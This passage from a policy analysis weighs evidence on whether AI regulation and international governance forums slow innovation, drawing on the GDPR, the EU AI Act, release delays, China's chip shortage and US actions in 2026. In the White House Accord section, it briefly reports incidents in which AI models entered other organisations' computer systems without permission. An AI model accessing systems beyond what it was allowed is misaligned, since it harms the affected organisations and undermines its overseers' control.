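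The economists fitted a model to these data and estimate that the rules act like a 2.5% tax on profit and reduce innovation in France by about 5.4%. The sharp drop at the threshold is strong evidence that the rules matter, because companies with 45 and 55 employees should otherwise be much alike. The 5.4% figure is less certain because it depends on the model.

The lost innovation consisted mainly of small improvements. Companies near the threshold that still innovated tended to attempt advances big enough to justify the cost of growing. In AI, where a few major advances may matter more than many minor ones, the loss could therefore be smaller than 5.4%. An AI law with a size threshold could also reduce innovation, as the French rules did, if companies stopped growing just below it. But exempting small companies also spares them fixed costs, which burden them most, so a legislature has to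 choose between the two problems or phase in the duties.

### Can rules make companies more innovative?

The opposing view, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that a well-designed rule can push companies to find improvements they had overlooked. It grew out of Michael Porter's work on environmental rules, including the 1995 article with Claas van der Linde that Abiri relies on. Economists usually distinguish two forms of the hypothesis. In the weak form, regulation leads companies to innovate more in the area it covers. In the strong form, the innovation saves or earns them more than the rule costs, so they become more competitive.

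The weak form has good support. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, who introduced these terms in 1997, found that American industries spent more on research after their environmental compliance costs rose, but did not obtain more patents. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) found clearer results for the EU's carbon market, which makes power plants and factories pay for their emissions. Regulated companies' low-carbon patents rose by as much as 10%, and their other patents did not fall.

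There is much less evidence for the strong form. Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson (2012) found that strict air quality rules under the Clean Air Act reduced the productivity of polluting American factories by about 2.6%, or 4.8% after correcting for some sources of bias. Paul Lanoie and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 4,200 facilities in seven wealthy countries and found that those under stricter policy did more environmental research. That research improved business results, but not by enough to cover the cost of the policy.

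Strict rules can make a particular industry more productive, but a government can't count on it. Eli Berman and Linda Bui (2001) found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive under some of the strictest air pollution rules in the United States, while refineries elsewhere became less productive.

The GDPR fits the weak form at best. The share of new apps that asked for access to sensitive information fell from about half before the law to 44% afterwards, though part of this decline continued an earlier trend. Demirer and colleagues also cite research finding that the data companies could still collect became more valuable to advertisers. Developers and advertisers adapted, but nothing in the studies of investment, apps or costs suggests that European companies ended up better off.

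### What carries over to AI

Fixed costs should be much the same problem for AI rules. Any duty to test, document and report requires some minimum amount of staff time, whatever the company's size. A rule that covers only frontier models avoids most of this problem, because the companies that build them already spend enormous sums. The GDPR had no such limit and affected more than 20 million companies.

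Legal uncertainty may be worse in AI than in privacy. Europe had data protection laws for decades before the GDPR, yet lawyers still could not say what some of the GDPR meant when it arrived. AI regulators have less experience to draw on, and the systems they oversee change faster.

The estimated cost increases do not apply directly to AI rules. AI companies use far more data and computing power than the average software company, so a rule that restricted training data could raise their costs by much more than 0.6%. A rule that required safety tests but did not restrict training data might cost a large developer less. The GDPR is also a poor guide to a licensing system in which a regulator could block a model's release. Such a system would be harsher, and the losses could exceed the ceiling.

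Joining a forum causes only a fraction of the harm measured for a law like the GDPR, because the country might have passed a comparable law anyway. Suppose joining raises the chance of a comparable AI law from 30% to 35%, and the law would reduce one kind of investment by 19.2%. The expected loss from joining is then 5% of 19.2%, or about 1% of that investment.

The history of US privacy law gives some reason to think that joining an international forum can raise the chance of a law only slightly. The United States endorsed the OECD's privacy guidelines in 1980, and more than four decades later it still had no general federal privacy law.

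## Has the EU AI Act slowed AI development in Europe?

Nobody has clearly shown that the AI Act has slowed AI development in Europe, but it is too early for a good test. Economists who measured the GDPR's effects had years of enforcement to study. The AI Act's most expensive duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so most of the available data cover how companies and investors behaved while waiting for those duties to take effect.

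The Act still matters for the argument about forums because it is the kind of binding law that critics fear, and its definition of AI comes from the OECD.

### A law that takes effect in stages

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and lawmakers added some during three years of negotiation. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in phases, as the law firm CMS explains.

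Much of the expected cost comes from the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Companies that sell these systems will have to manage their risks, keep detailed technical records and make human oversight possible. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* lists the new dates.

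| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI, and a duty to give staff basic AI training |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Some transparency duties, and power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | Deadline for marking AI-generated content, and a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent |
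| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products |

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because it was not ready to apply them. Another law firm, Cooley, says key technical standards were still missing, so companies could not be sure how to demonstrate compliance. National authorities were also slow to start work. Uncertainty may therefore have harmed companies before any of the high-risk duties applied, and the postponement lengthens their wait as well as delaying the expense of compliance.

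The rest of the Act has gone ahead. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, warned its members not to mistake the Omnibus for a general slowdown in enforcement. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its full powers to investigate and punish violations.

The AI Act was only proposed in April 2021, so a study that looks for a change after that date measures the reaction to a proposal. Finding no change would be only mildly reassuring. If American investors react as they did to the GDPR, pulling back only once enforcement begins, most of the damage would not appear until the duties for high-risk systems apply.

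### Patents kept rising

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) report the most optimistic findings in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics. They examined patenting around the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act, using a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They conclude that none of the three reduced European innovation, and that rules combined with industrial policy encouraged it.

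The evidence on AI is limited. Only about 102,000 of the 4.7 million applications concern core AI techniques such as neural networks and machine learning. Tomić and Dragičević also used only one year of data after the proposal, comparing the 2021 figure with the yearly average for 2016–20.

| Origin of AI patents | Growth from 2016–20 average to 2021 |
|---|---|
| EU | 97.9% |
| United States | 78.6% |
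| Rest of the world | 102.3% |

One year of patent data is too little to judge whether the Act slowed AI development in Europe. The first months of 2021 came before the proposal, and companies had probably done much of the research behind that year's patents before 2021, so the figures mostly describe European AI research that predates the Act.

Comparing one year with a five-year average can also hide a slowdown. Suppose a country files 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 AI patents in the five years before a proposal, an average of 140. If filings then stall at 180, they will still be 29% above that average, which looks like growth.

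The choice of patent office also makes it harder to compare Europe with the United States. European companies apply to the European Patent Office to protect their inventions at home, while American companies apply there only if the European market matters enough to them. If the Act made American companies less interested in selling AI in Europe, they might file fewer applications there, and European companies would appear to be doing better by comparison.

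Tomić and Dragičević repeated the comparison using only what they consider high-quality patents, and the EU's lead over the United States grew slightly. But their filter selects patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three countries, so a patent owned jointly by a French and a German company qualifies, while one owned by companies in California and Texas does not. The filter may therefore favor Europe because it has many small countries close together.

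The study also used synthetic control, comparing the EU with a weighted mix of other countries. For AI, the best match was half United States, and the rest was Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. After the AI Act was proposed, the EU's AI patent share was 3.8 percentage points higher than the mix's. The abstract describes a 33-country dataset for this comparison, but the mix could draw on only 11 countries. The 33 belong to a separate analysis of research spending.

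To test whether a gap this large could be chance, Tomić and Dragičević ran the same calculation for each of the 11 other countries, as if that country had proposed the Act. The EU had the seventh-largest shortfall of the 12, which gives a p-value of 7/12, or 0.583. The result therefore looks like ordinary variation between countries and is not evidence that the Act helped or harmed patenting. The test could not have shown harm at the usual 0.05 cutoff, because even the largest shortfall would have given a p-value of 1/12, or 0.083. They accept that a single year of data rules out stronger claims.

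One study attributes the rise in AI patents to companies responding to years of policy signals from the EU. It counted 17 EU policy documents on AI, including the 2018 strategy and the 2019 ethics guidelines, and found that patents rose along with the running total of documents. But a running total can only go up, and AI patents were rising worldwide. Breakthroughs in AI could easily have led to both the documents and the patents.

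The paper does show that European AI patenting did not collapse as soon as the Commission proposed the Act. But the EU fell further behind the United States in total research spending, which rose from 2.13% of GDP in 2018–20 to 2.22% in 2021–23 in the EU and from 3.21% to 3.55% in the United States.

### New companies and medical devices

Evidence on startups is less favourable to the Act. A student thesis used difference-in-differences on Crunchbase records of more than 55,000 AI startups from 2005 to 2023. It found that the number of new AI startups in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after April 2021. The result held in several other checks, including comparisons with the rest of the world.

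The same thesis found that the GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect on AI startups. It would be odd if the GDPR, with its heavy fines, barely affected founders while the AI Act strongly discouraged them when it was only a proposal. This makes it more likely that something else caused Europe and the United States to diverge after 2021.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could distort a comparison of AI startups in the EU and the United States before and after the Act. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that as generative AI spread, industries more exposed to it had 20% more startup formation than less exposed ones. American founders were well placed to benefit because the United States had most of the leading AI companies and far more venture capital. For example, if the number of new AI startups rose from 1,000 to 1,100 a year in the EU and from 1,000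 to 1,500 in the United States, difference-in-differences would attribute a loss of 400 a year to the Act. If the American boom alone accounted for 350 of those, the true loss would be 50.

A better test would compare two kinds of AI startup within each region. The 2021 proposal would have put heavy duties on hiring software and almost none on video games. If the Act discouraged founders, AI hiring startups should have fallen behind AI games startups in Europe but not in the United States. Researchers could also look only at the 19 months between the proposal and the release of ChatGPT.

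*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined approvals of AI-enabled devices, new patents and venture funding in healthcare over six years. It found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act's announcement. The one exception was a difference between the averages for EU and non-EU countries in OECD data, but that alone does not show that the Act caused it.

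Medical devices are an unusual case because they already need approval under other EU rules. At an event covered by RAPS (2025), the professional society for regulatory affairs, a speaker, Hovestadt, argued that existing medical device law already deals with AI and that the EU should repeal the AI Act for these products. He also said it was difficult to bring AI devices to market and find investors. If he is right about the overlap, the Act's announcement may have changed little because approval was already slow. The Act's high-risk duties also don't apply to AI in these products until August 2028, more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

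### Why the results conflict

Patent counts and startup counts measure different groups of companies. Large companies file most patents, while many AI startups never file one, especially if they build a product on another company's model. A rule with high fixed costs could therefore reduce the number of startups without affecting the number of patents.

The studies also cover different years. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so patent data lag. The AI patent comparison ends in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, while the startup comparison includes the first year of the boom that followed. Both could be accurate, since Europe may have kept up in patenting in 2021 and then fallen behind in starting new companies by 2023, for reasons that may or may not include the Act.

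Public money makes it even harder to isolate the Act's effect. The EU adopted it alongside large programmes for research and computer chips. Tomić and Dragičević tried to separate AI regulation from this industrial policy but could not, because the two were too closely correlated (above 0.95). They therefore treat their AI result as the effect of the whole package. For 2021, even that interpretation is too broad, because the €43 billion Chips Act did not become law until September 2023. For later years, subsidies could hide harm caused by the rules, or make companies seem to be coping with the rules on their own when public money was covering part of their costs.

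The startup result is a more important warning than the patent result, since we would expect compliance costs to hurt new companies first. But it is weak evidence about how much harm the Act did, because the post-ChatGPT boom was so large.

### What developers report

Surveys can reveal effects that patents and company counts miss, such as developers dropping features. Jones (2025), in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, describes survey results from the App Association, a trade group. Nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of small American ones. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, mostly because of data handling and safety checks.

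The App Association, which published the survey results, lobbies on these issues. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of the group's funding. Apple has its own disputes with EU regulators, so the survey should not count as independent evidence.

Even at face value, the results suggest a modest difference between the regions. The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet 44% of the American companies reported delays. At most, about 16 points of the European figure reflect factors particular to Europe, including the GDPR and every other European rule. The Act's high-risk duties had not begun when the companies answered.

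The group's later survey, in February 2026, found that 58% of EU and UK developers had delayed launches because of regulation. According to TechRound's *Experts Comment*, average annual losses per company ranged from €94,000 to €322,000. The AI Act is not British law, so a figure that combines the two markets is weak evidence of the Act's effect.

Before the Act passed, the German AI association KI Verband published a survey of 113 EU-based AI startups and a group of venture capital firms. Of the investors, 73% expected the Act to reduce the competitiveness of European AI startups. Between 33% and 50% of the startups' systems would have counted as high-risk under the draft, far more than the Commission had assumed. These answers are useful evidence of worry at the time, but they were forecasts, and lawmakers later changed the draft.

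*AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), a master's thesis comparing France with Britain, estimated that business adoption of AI was 35 percentage points lower where an AI policy existed. This estimate is too unreliable to use as evidence. The adoption data came from Kaggle, a site where anyone can upload a dataset. British official statistics put the share of businesses using AI at 15% in September 2024, so a drop of 35 points from that level would be impossible.

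### Products that reached Europe late

Delayed launches are the most visible sign of regulation's effects. Companies often name the law they blame, and it has usually been one other than the AI Act.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after the US and UK launch | GDPR |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta postponed the launch in June 2024; it arrived in March 2025 | GDPR |
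| Apple Intelligence | Apple announced the delay in June 2024; it reached iPhones in spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama model for images and text | Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold it | "Unpredictable" regulation; mainly the GDPR |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Arrived in October 2024, about a month after the US launch | AI Act, according to some commentators |

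The Irish data protection regulator was involved in both chatbot cases. Google postponed Bard after the regulator raised concerns, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In June 2024 the regulator asked Meta to delay training its models on European users' Facebook and Instagram posts. According to Tech Monitor, Meta postponed the launch of its assistant, saying it would give Europeans "a second-rate experience" without this data.

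A month later, Meta said in a statement quoted by CoinGeek that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some of their services to competitors.

The voice mode is the only case in the table that commentators linked to the AI Act. Some suspected OpenAI was worried about the Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school. OpenAI announced the European launch on 22 October 2024 (Taylor Wessing, 2024), more than three months before the ban applied. Users in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, had to wait too. The Act may have made OpenAI more cautious, but it did not prohibit the launch.

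Well-known delays can give a misleading picture, because on-time releases rarely make the news. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* addresses this problem by counting all the releases GovAI could find, a total of 375 language models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these models in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its models in the EU.

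The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection rules were the biggest obstacle, especially to training on personal data. In nine cases the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model, but its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study period and could not yet lead to fines.

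Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act. If companies held back 7% of releases there, laws that exist only in the EU can explain at most the other four percentage points of the EU's rate. GovAI thinks much of even that difference comes from stricter enforcement of data protection law in the EU and slower guidance on how it applies to AI. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), John Lidiard, one of the researchers, says governments should consider delays to model access when they design AI rules.

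Companies' explanations for delays are not always reliable. According to CEPA, many European policymakers believe companies delay products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. Outsiders can rarely tell which is true. Privacy campaigners also object to blaming the law for delays. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports their view that companies should make sure a product is legal before bringing it to the EU.

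Delays have generally been short for top-ranked models. The longest was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. European developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day, so companies building products on it did not have to wait. GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier to access, since US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model.

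When American companies launch AI products late in Europe, the delay does the most harm to the people and businesses that want to use them. It may help European developers by temporarily keeping a strong competitor out of their home market. Such delays are therefore evidence that regulation can slow AI adoption in Europe, but poor evidence that it slows European AI development.

### The Draghi report and its critics

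Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case that regulation holds Europe back. His September 2024 report for the European Commission named the regulatory burden as one of the main causes of Europe's weak competitiveness. Tomić and Dragičević summarise the argument as companies spending money on documentation that could have gone to research. A year later Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act until the risks of AI were better understood, and he has since got part of what he wanted through the Omnibus.

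Critics reply that Europe's problems are mainly structural. Draghi agreed with much of this. In his report, he also blamed fragmented markets, a shortage of capital and expensive energy, and found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. That is a serious handicap for anyone who wants to run a large data centre, and repealing the AI Act would not lower electricity prices. The disagreement is about how much of Europe's lag comes from regulation.

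Tomić and Dragičević used data from 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much each of six factors contributed to the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. Regulatory stringency accounted for 1.7% of the gap, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51%, a smaller high-tech sector for 48%, and public research funding for 34%.

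This result is very weak evidence about the AI Act's effects, because the data end in 2023, before the EU adopted it. The measure of regulation was an OECD index of how far product market rules restrict competition, for example through state ownership and licensing. A strict AI or privacy law would barely change that index.

The ranking of the other factors is also uncertain. The six shares add up to about 155%, which Tomić and Dragičević attribute to overlap between the factors. Public research funding is part of total research spending, so it explains some of the gap by definition. And if regulation discouraged technology companies over the years, the harm would appear in the data as a smaller high-tech sector and be counted as an effect of the sector's size instead of regulation.

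Investment figures better support the structural view. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), the United States devoted 34% of its €1.33 trillion in venture capital to AI between 2020 and 2025 (about €452 billion), while Europe devoted 18% of its €252 billion (about €45 billion). If Europe had matched the American percentage, it would still have invested only €86 billion. An AI law might explain why Europe spends a smaller share on AI, but it is unlikely to explain why Europe's whole venture capital market is a fifth the size of the American one.

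Some opponents of the Act, including Nagrath (2026) in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argue that American companies bear most of its cost because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. Nagrath cites a count of 40 American foundation models against three European ones. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the computing threshold for the Act's strictest model duties, seven are American and one is European. She worries that the burden on American companies helps Chinese companies, which sell little in Europe. If American companies do bear most of the cost, the Act cannot be the main reason that European developers trail American ones, though small European companies could still suffer more from a given expense.

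In contrast, Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation, argues that the Act could reduce Europe's dependence on American technology if the EU also reformed its capital markets. It says clear rules would give European companies a stable market to build for. This is possible but untested, and most of the benefit may come from the capital market reforms.

Europe's shallow capital markets and its regulation may also reinforce each other's effects. The European Commission's report found that EU investors provide most of the money in early funding rounds for EU AI startups, but only 26% in deals above €25 million, where most comes from the United States and Britain. European AI companies that need large sums to grow therefore depend heavily on foreign investors, including the Americans who pulled back after the GDPR. Deeper capital markets at home would make the same rules less burdensome.

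## Have countries that joined forums fallen behind those that stayed out?

Economists can measure what a law like the GDPR costs, but a country can attend every forum without passing such a law. A more direct test of whether joining does harm is to compare countries' records in the forums with the state of their AI industries. This comparison is limited because every leading country has joined at least one forum, so there is none that stayed out to compare them with.

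### What seven countries endorsed

The table covers the United States, China and five other countries that differ in size, wealth and approach to regulation. For the Council of Europe treaty, "yes" means the country has signed it.

| Text | US | China | UK | France | Japan | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 AI principles, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the G20 | Yes |
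| Founding statement of the Partnership, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe treaty, from 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Only through the EU | Yes | No | No |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
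| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States endorsed six of the seven texts and China only four, although American officials object more loudly to global governance of AI. Japan endorsed all seven. A different choice of texts would change these counts. For example, China also backed UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, when the United States was not a UNESCO member.

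Unlike the others, the San Francisco Declaration concerns protecting AI supply chains rather than governing AI. The United States and nine partners signed it on 15 November at a retreat that Helberg convened, according to The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026).

The United States endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, even though a White House press release, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of Kratsios's speech there. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration appeared a day later than expected, with 88 supporters that included the United States and China. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency that finances farming.

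Endorsing the text committed countries to very little. The text is about two pages long, uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and mostly "takes note" of projects such as a shared library of AI safety tools. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Israel and Iran.

### How the seven regulate and how they are doing

The next table shows each country's binding rules and its position in AI. The shares of computing power are the UN Panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers, in which the other five countries and the rest of the world together account for 10%.

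| Country | Binding AI rules | Leading models | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | No general federal law; state laws and export controls | Most of the best public models | 75% |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and labels for AI content | The best open-weight models | 15% |
| UK | No general AI law | Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American | Under 10% |
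| France | EU AI Act | Mistral, well behind the leaders | Under 10% |
| Japan | A 2025 law without fines | No frontier developer | Under 10% |
| Singapore | Narrow laws on particular harms | No frontier developer | Under 10% |
| India | Existing laws | No frontier developer | Under 10% |

Investment is similarly lopsided. According to the European Commission, American AI companies raised about ten times as much venture capital as European ones between 2020 and 2025. Chinese totals are harder to compare because the state supplies much of the money.

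Supporters of forums can point out that the United States led in AI in 2018, when it was resisting the Canadian and French panel. It kept its lead while endorsing a series of texts from 2019 to 2024, and still led after refusing to sign in Paris. If endorsing texts did serious damage, some of it should have shown up during those years.

Critics can point out that the gap between American and Chinese models that Abiri cites narrowed mostly while the Biden administration was still signing declarations. However, China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration too, so the declaration could explain the narrowing only if it restrained the United States more than China. That is possible, since a country can endorse a declaration and then cheat, but the shrinking gap is not evidence of it, because Chinese engineers may simply have become better at building models.

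The other five countries provide little evidence for either side. Japan has endorsed everything in the table and has no frontier developer, but it had none before 2019 either. Britain refused to sign at the Paris summit, which France hosted, and neither country has since caught up with the United States or fallen out of the second rank.

### China joined, regulated and stayed close

China has joined international forums and regulated AI at home without falling far behind. It has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022 and on public chatbots since 2023. Companies must file many chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public.

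Chinese developers are nevertheless a few months behind the best American ones. They release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days such models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, compared with 177 for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo.

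Other measures give similar results. On an index of model capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55 when it came out in October. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and it cost twice as much to use.

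All these figures compare models that the public can use. American companies have held back some of their most capable models or offered them only to selected customers, so the real gap between American and Chinese laboratories may be larger.

The main obstacle for Chinese companies seems to be a shortage of chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Releasing a model's weights partly eases the shortage, since other organisations can then run the model on their own machines.

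The shortage is also visible in China's data centres. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is also scarce. Epoch AI separately estimates the ratio of Nvidia's usable supply to Huawei's at 73 to 1 in 2026, and expects it to fall to 11 to 1 in 2028.

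The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would give it less than half of Nvidia's output. The Council argues for keeping American export controls on chips, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but Epoch AI's estimates also put Huawei behind Nvidia.

Those export controls are a large part of why China lacks chips, and they came from a rival's policy rather than from a forum or a Chinese AI law. China's example shows that a country can regulate AI and still come close to the frontier with a small fraction of the leader's computing power. China's own rules may still have slowed its companies, since without them Chinese models might have been one month behind instead of three.

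### American restraint that came from home

In June 2026 the US government took two of the world's most capable models off the market, and no forum text has ever had that effect. The United States is therefore not an example of what happens when companies face no restraint.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary vetting of frontier models before their release. Newsday (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. The government first wanted 90 days with each model but settled for 30, reportedly after lobbying.

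Ten days later the Commerce Department, citing national security, sent Anthropic an export control directive. The directive required the company to suspend access to its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Mythos had already caused concern because it was so good at hacking. According to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

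The government then backed down in stages, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a select group of large American companies and agencies. It withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. In the same period OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

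Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that critics called the directive a licensing system by another name, days after the executive order had ruled one out. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of the Biden administration, had already described Trump's approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement" (quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, 2026). She meant a greater reliance on tools such as trade restrictions, immigration controls and industrial policy.

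The strongest complaint about competitiveness came from the Brookings Institution, where Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the directive undermined the administration's own plan to sell American AI to the world. Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology, and he expects the same reaction now.

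There are signs that Kerry is right. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, presented the affair as a lesson in relying too much on certain models. The EU lost its access to Mythos within days of Anthropic offering it. Kerry also counts 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI, though many of these must have begun before June. He still wants Congress to regulate AI, but through a proper law instead of what he calls "haphazard lurches".

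How much the directive harmed American competitiveness is unknown. The models were unavailable to the public for about 18 days, a fifth of the 93-day lead over Kimi, but research could continue while sales were paused. Chatham House notes that restricting a model just before its release does not slow development at the frontier. However, the directive also covered foreign employees of American companies, so it may have delayed some work at those companies.

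#### The White House Accord

A second American restraint is soft law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Super intelligence is now the administration's official term for AI. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up for frontier models:

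- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do during training and use, and that stop it from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, they promised to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI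 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

This is similar in form to what companies promised at the Seoul summit, but adds outside audits and board oversight. The pressure for it came from domestic events, not from any forum. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

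The accord's voluntary promises could also harden into law, as Kratsios fears would happen with international talks. The accord says that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this a vague reference that keeps a tougher federal regime possible. Trump himself called the pact "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". An American company that worries about voluntary promises becoming law therefore has at least as much reason to watch the federal government as the talks in Geneva.

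### Why the comparison proves little

Any pattern at the frontier rests on only two cases, the United States and China, which differ in their political systems, universities, capital markets, chip supply and much else. Their record in the forums is one difference among dozens, and both endorsed the two summit texts that everyone else in the table endorsed.

Countries also choose whether to join, and strong ones lose less by refusing. Suppose joining a forum has no effect on growth, and the AI industries of four strong countries grow by 30% a year while those of 16 weaker countries grow by 10%. Three of the strong countries stay out because they see little to gain, and so do two of the weaker ones.

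| Group | Strong countries | Weaker countries | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed out | 3 | 2 | 22% |
| Joined | 1 | 14 | 11.3% |

The joiners appear to grow at half the speed of the others, even though joining had no effect on their growth. The bias could also make joining look beneficial. A government planning to invest heavily in AI may join every forum it can, and growth caused by the investment would then be attributed to the forums.

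Other events between 2019 and 2026 also make the comparison difficult. The United States restricted chip exports to China, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and investment in AI rose sharply. Each of these probably affected countries' rankings more than all the declarations in the table combined. Countries were not assigned to forums at random, so there is no simple way to separate the effect of joining from everything else.

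### What a better study would look like

A more useful study would set frontier models aside and look at countries further down the ranking, which are more numerous and more alike. Studies of the GDPR and the AI Act offer limited guidance for designing one, because they estimate the effect of a law, not of joining a forum. The research on the G20 and climate is more relevant because it examines pressure among forum members, but it did not measure how their economies fared.

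A study could reasonably start with the early years of the Partnership, which admitted 14 more members in batches between late 2020 and 2022, after its launch. It could measure the share of businesses using AI, or the number of new AI companies per million people, for several years before and after each country joined. It would compare each new member with similar countries that had not yet joined, until the 2024 merger brought in the rest of the OECD.

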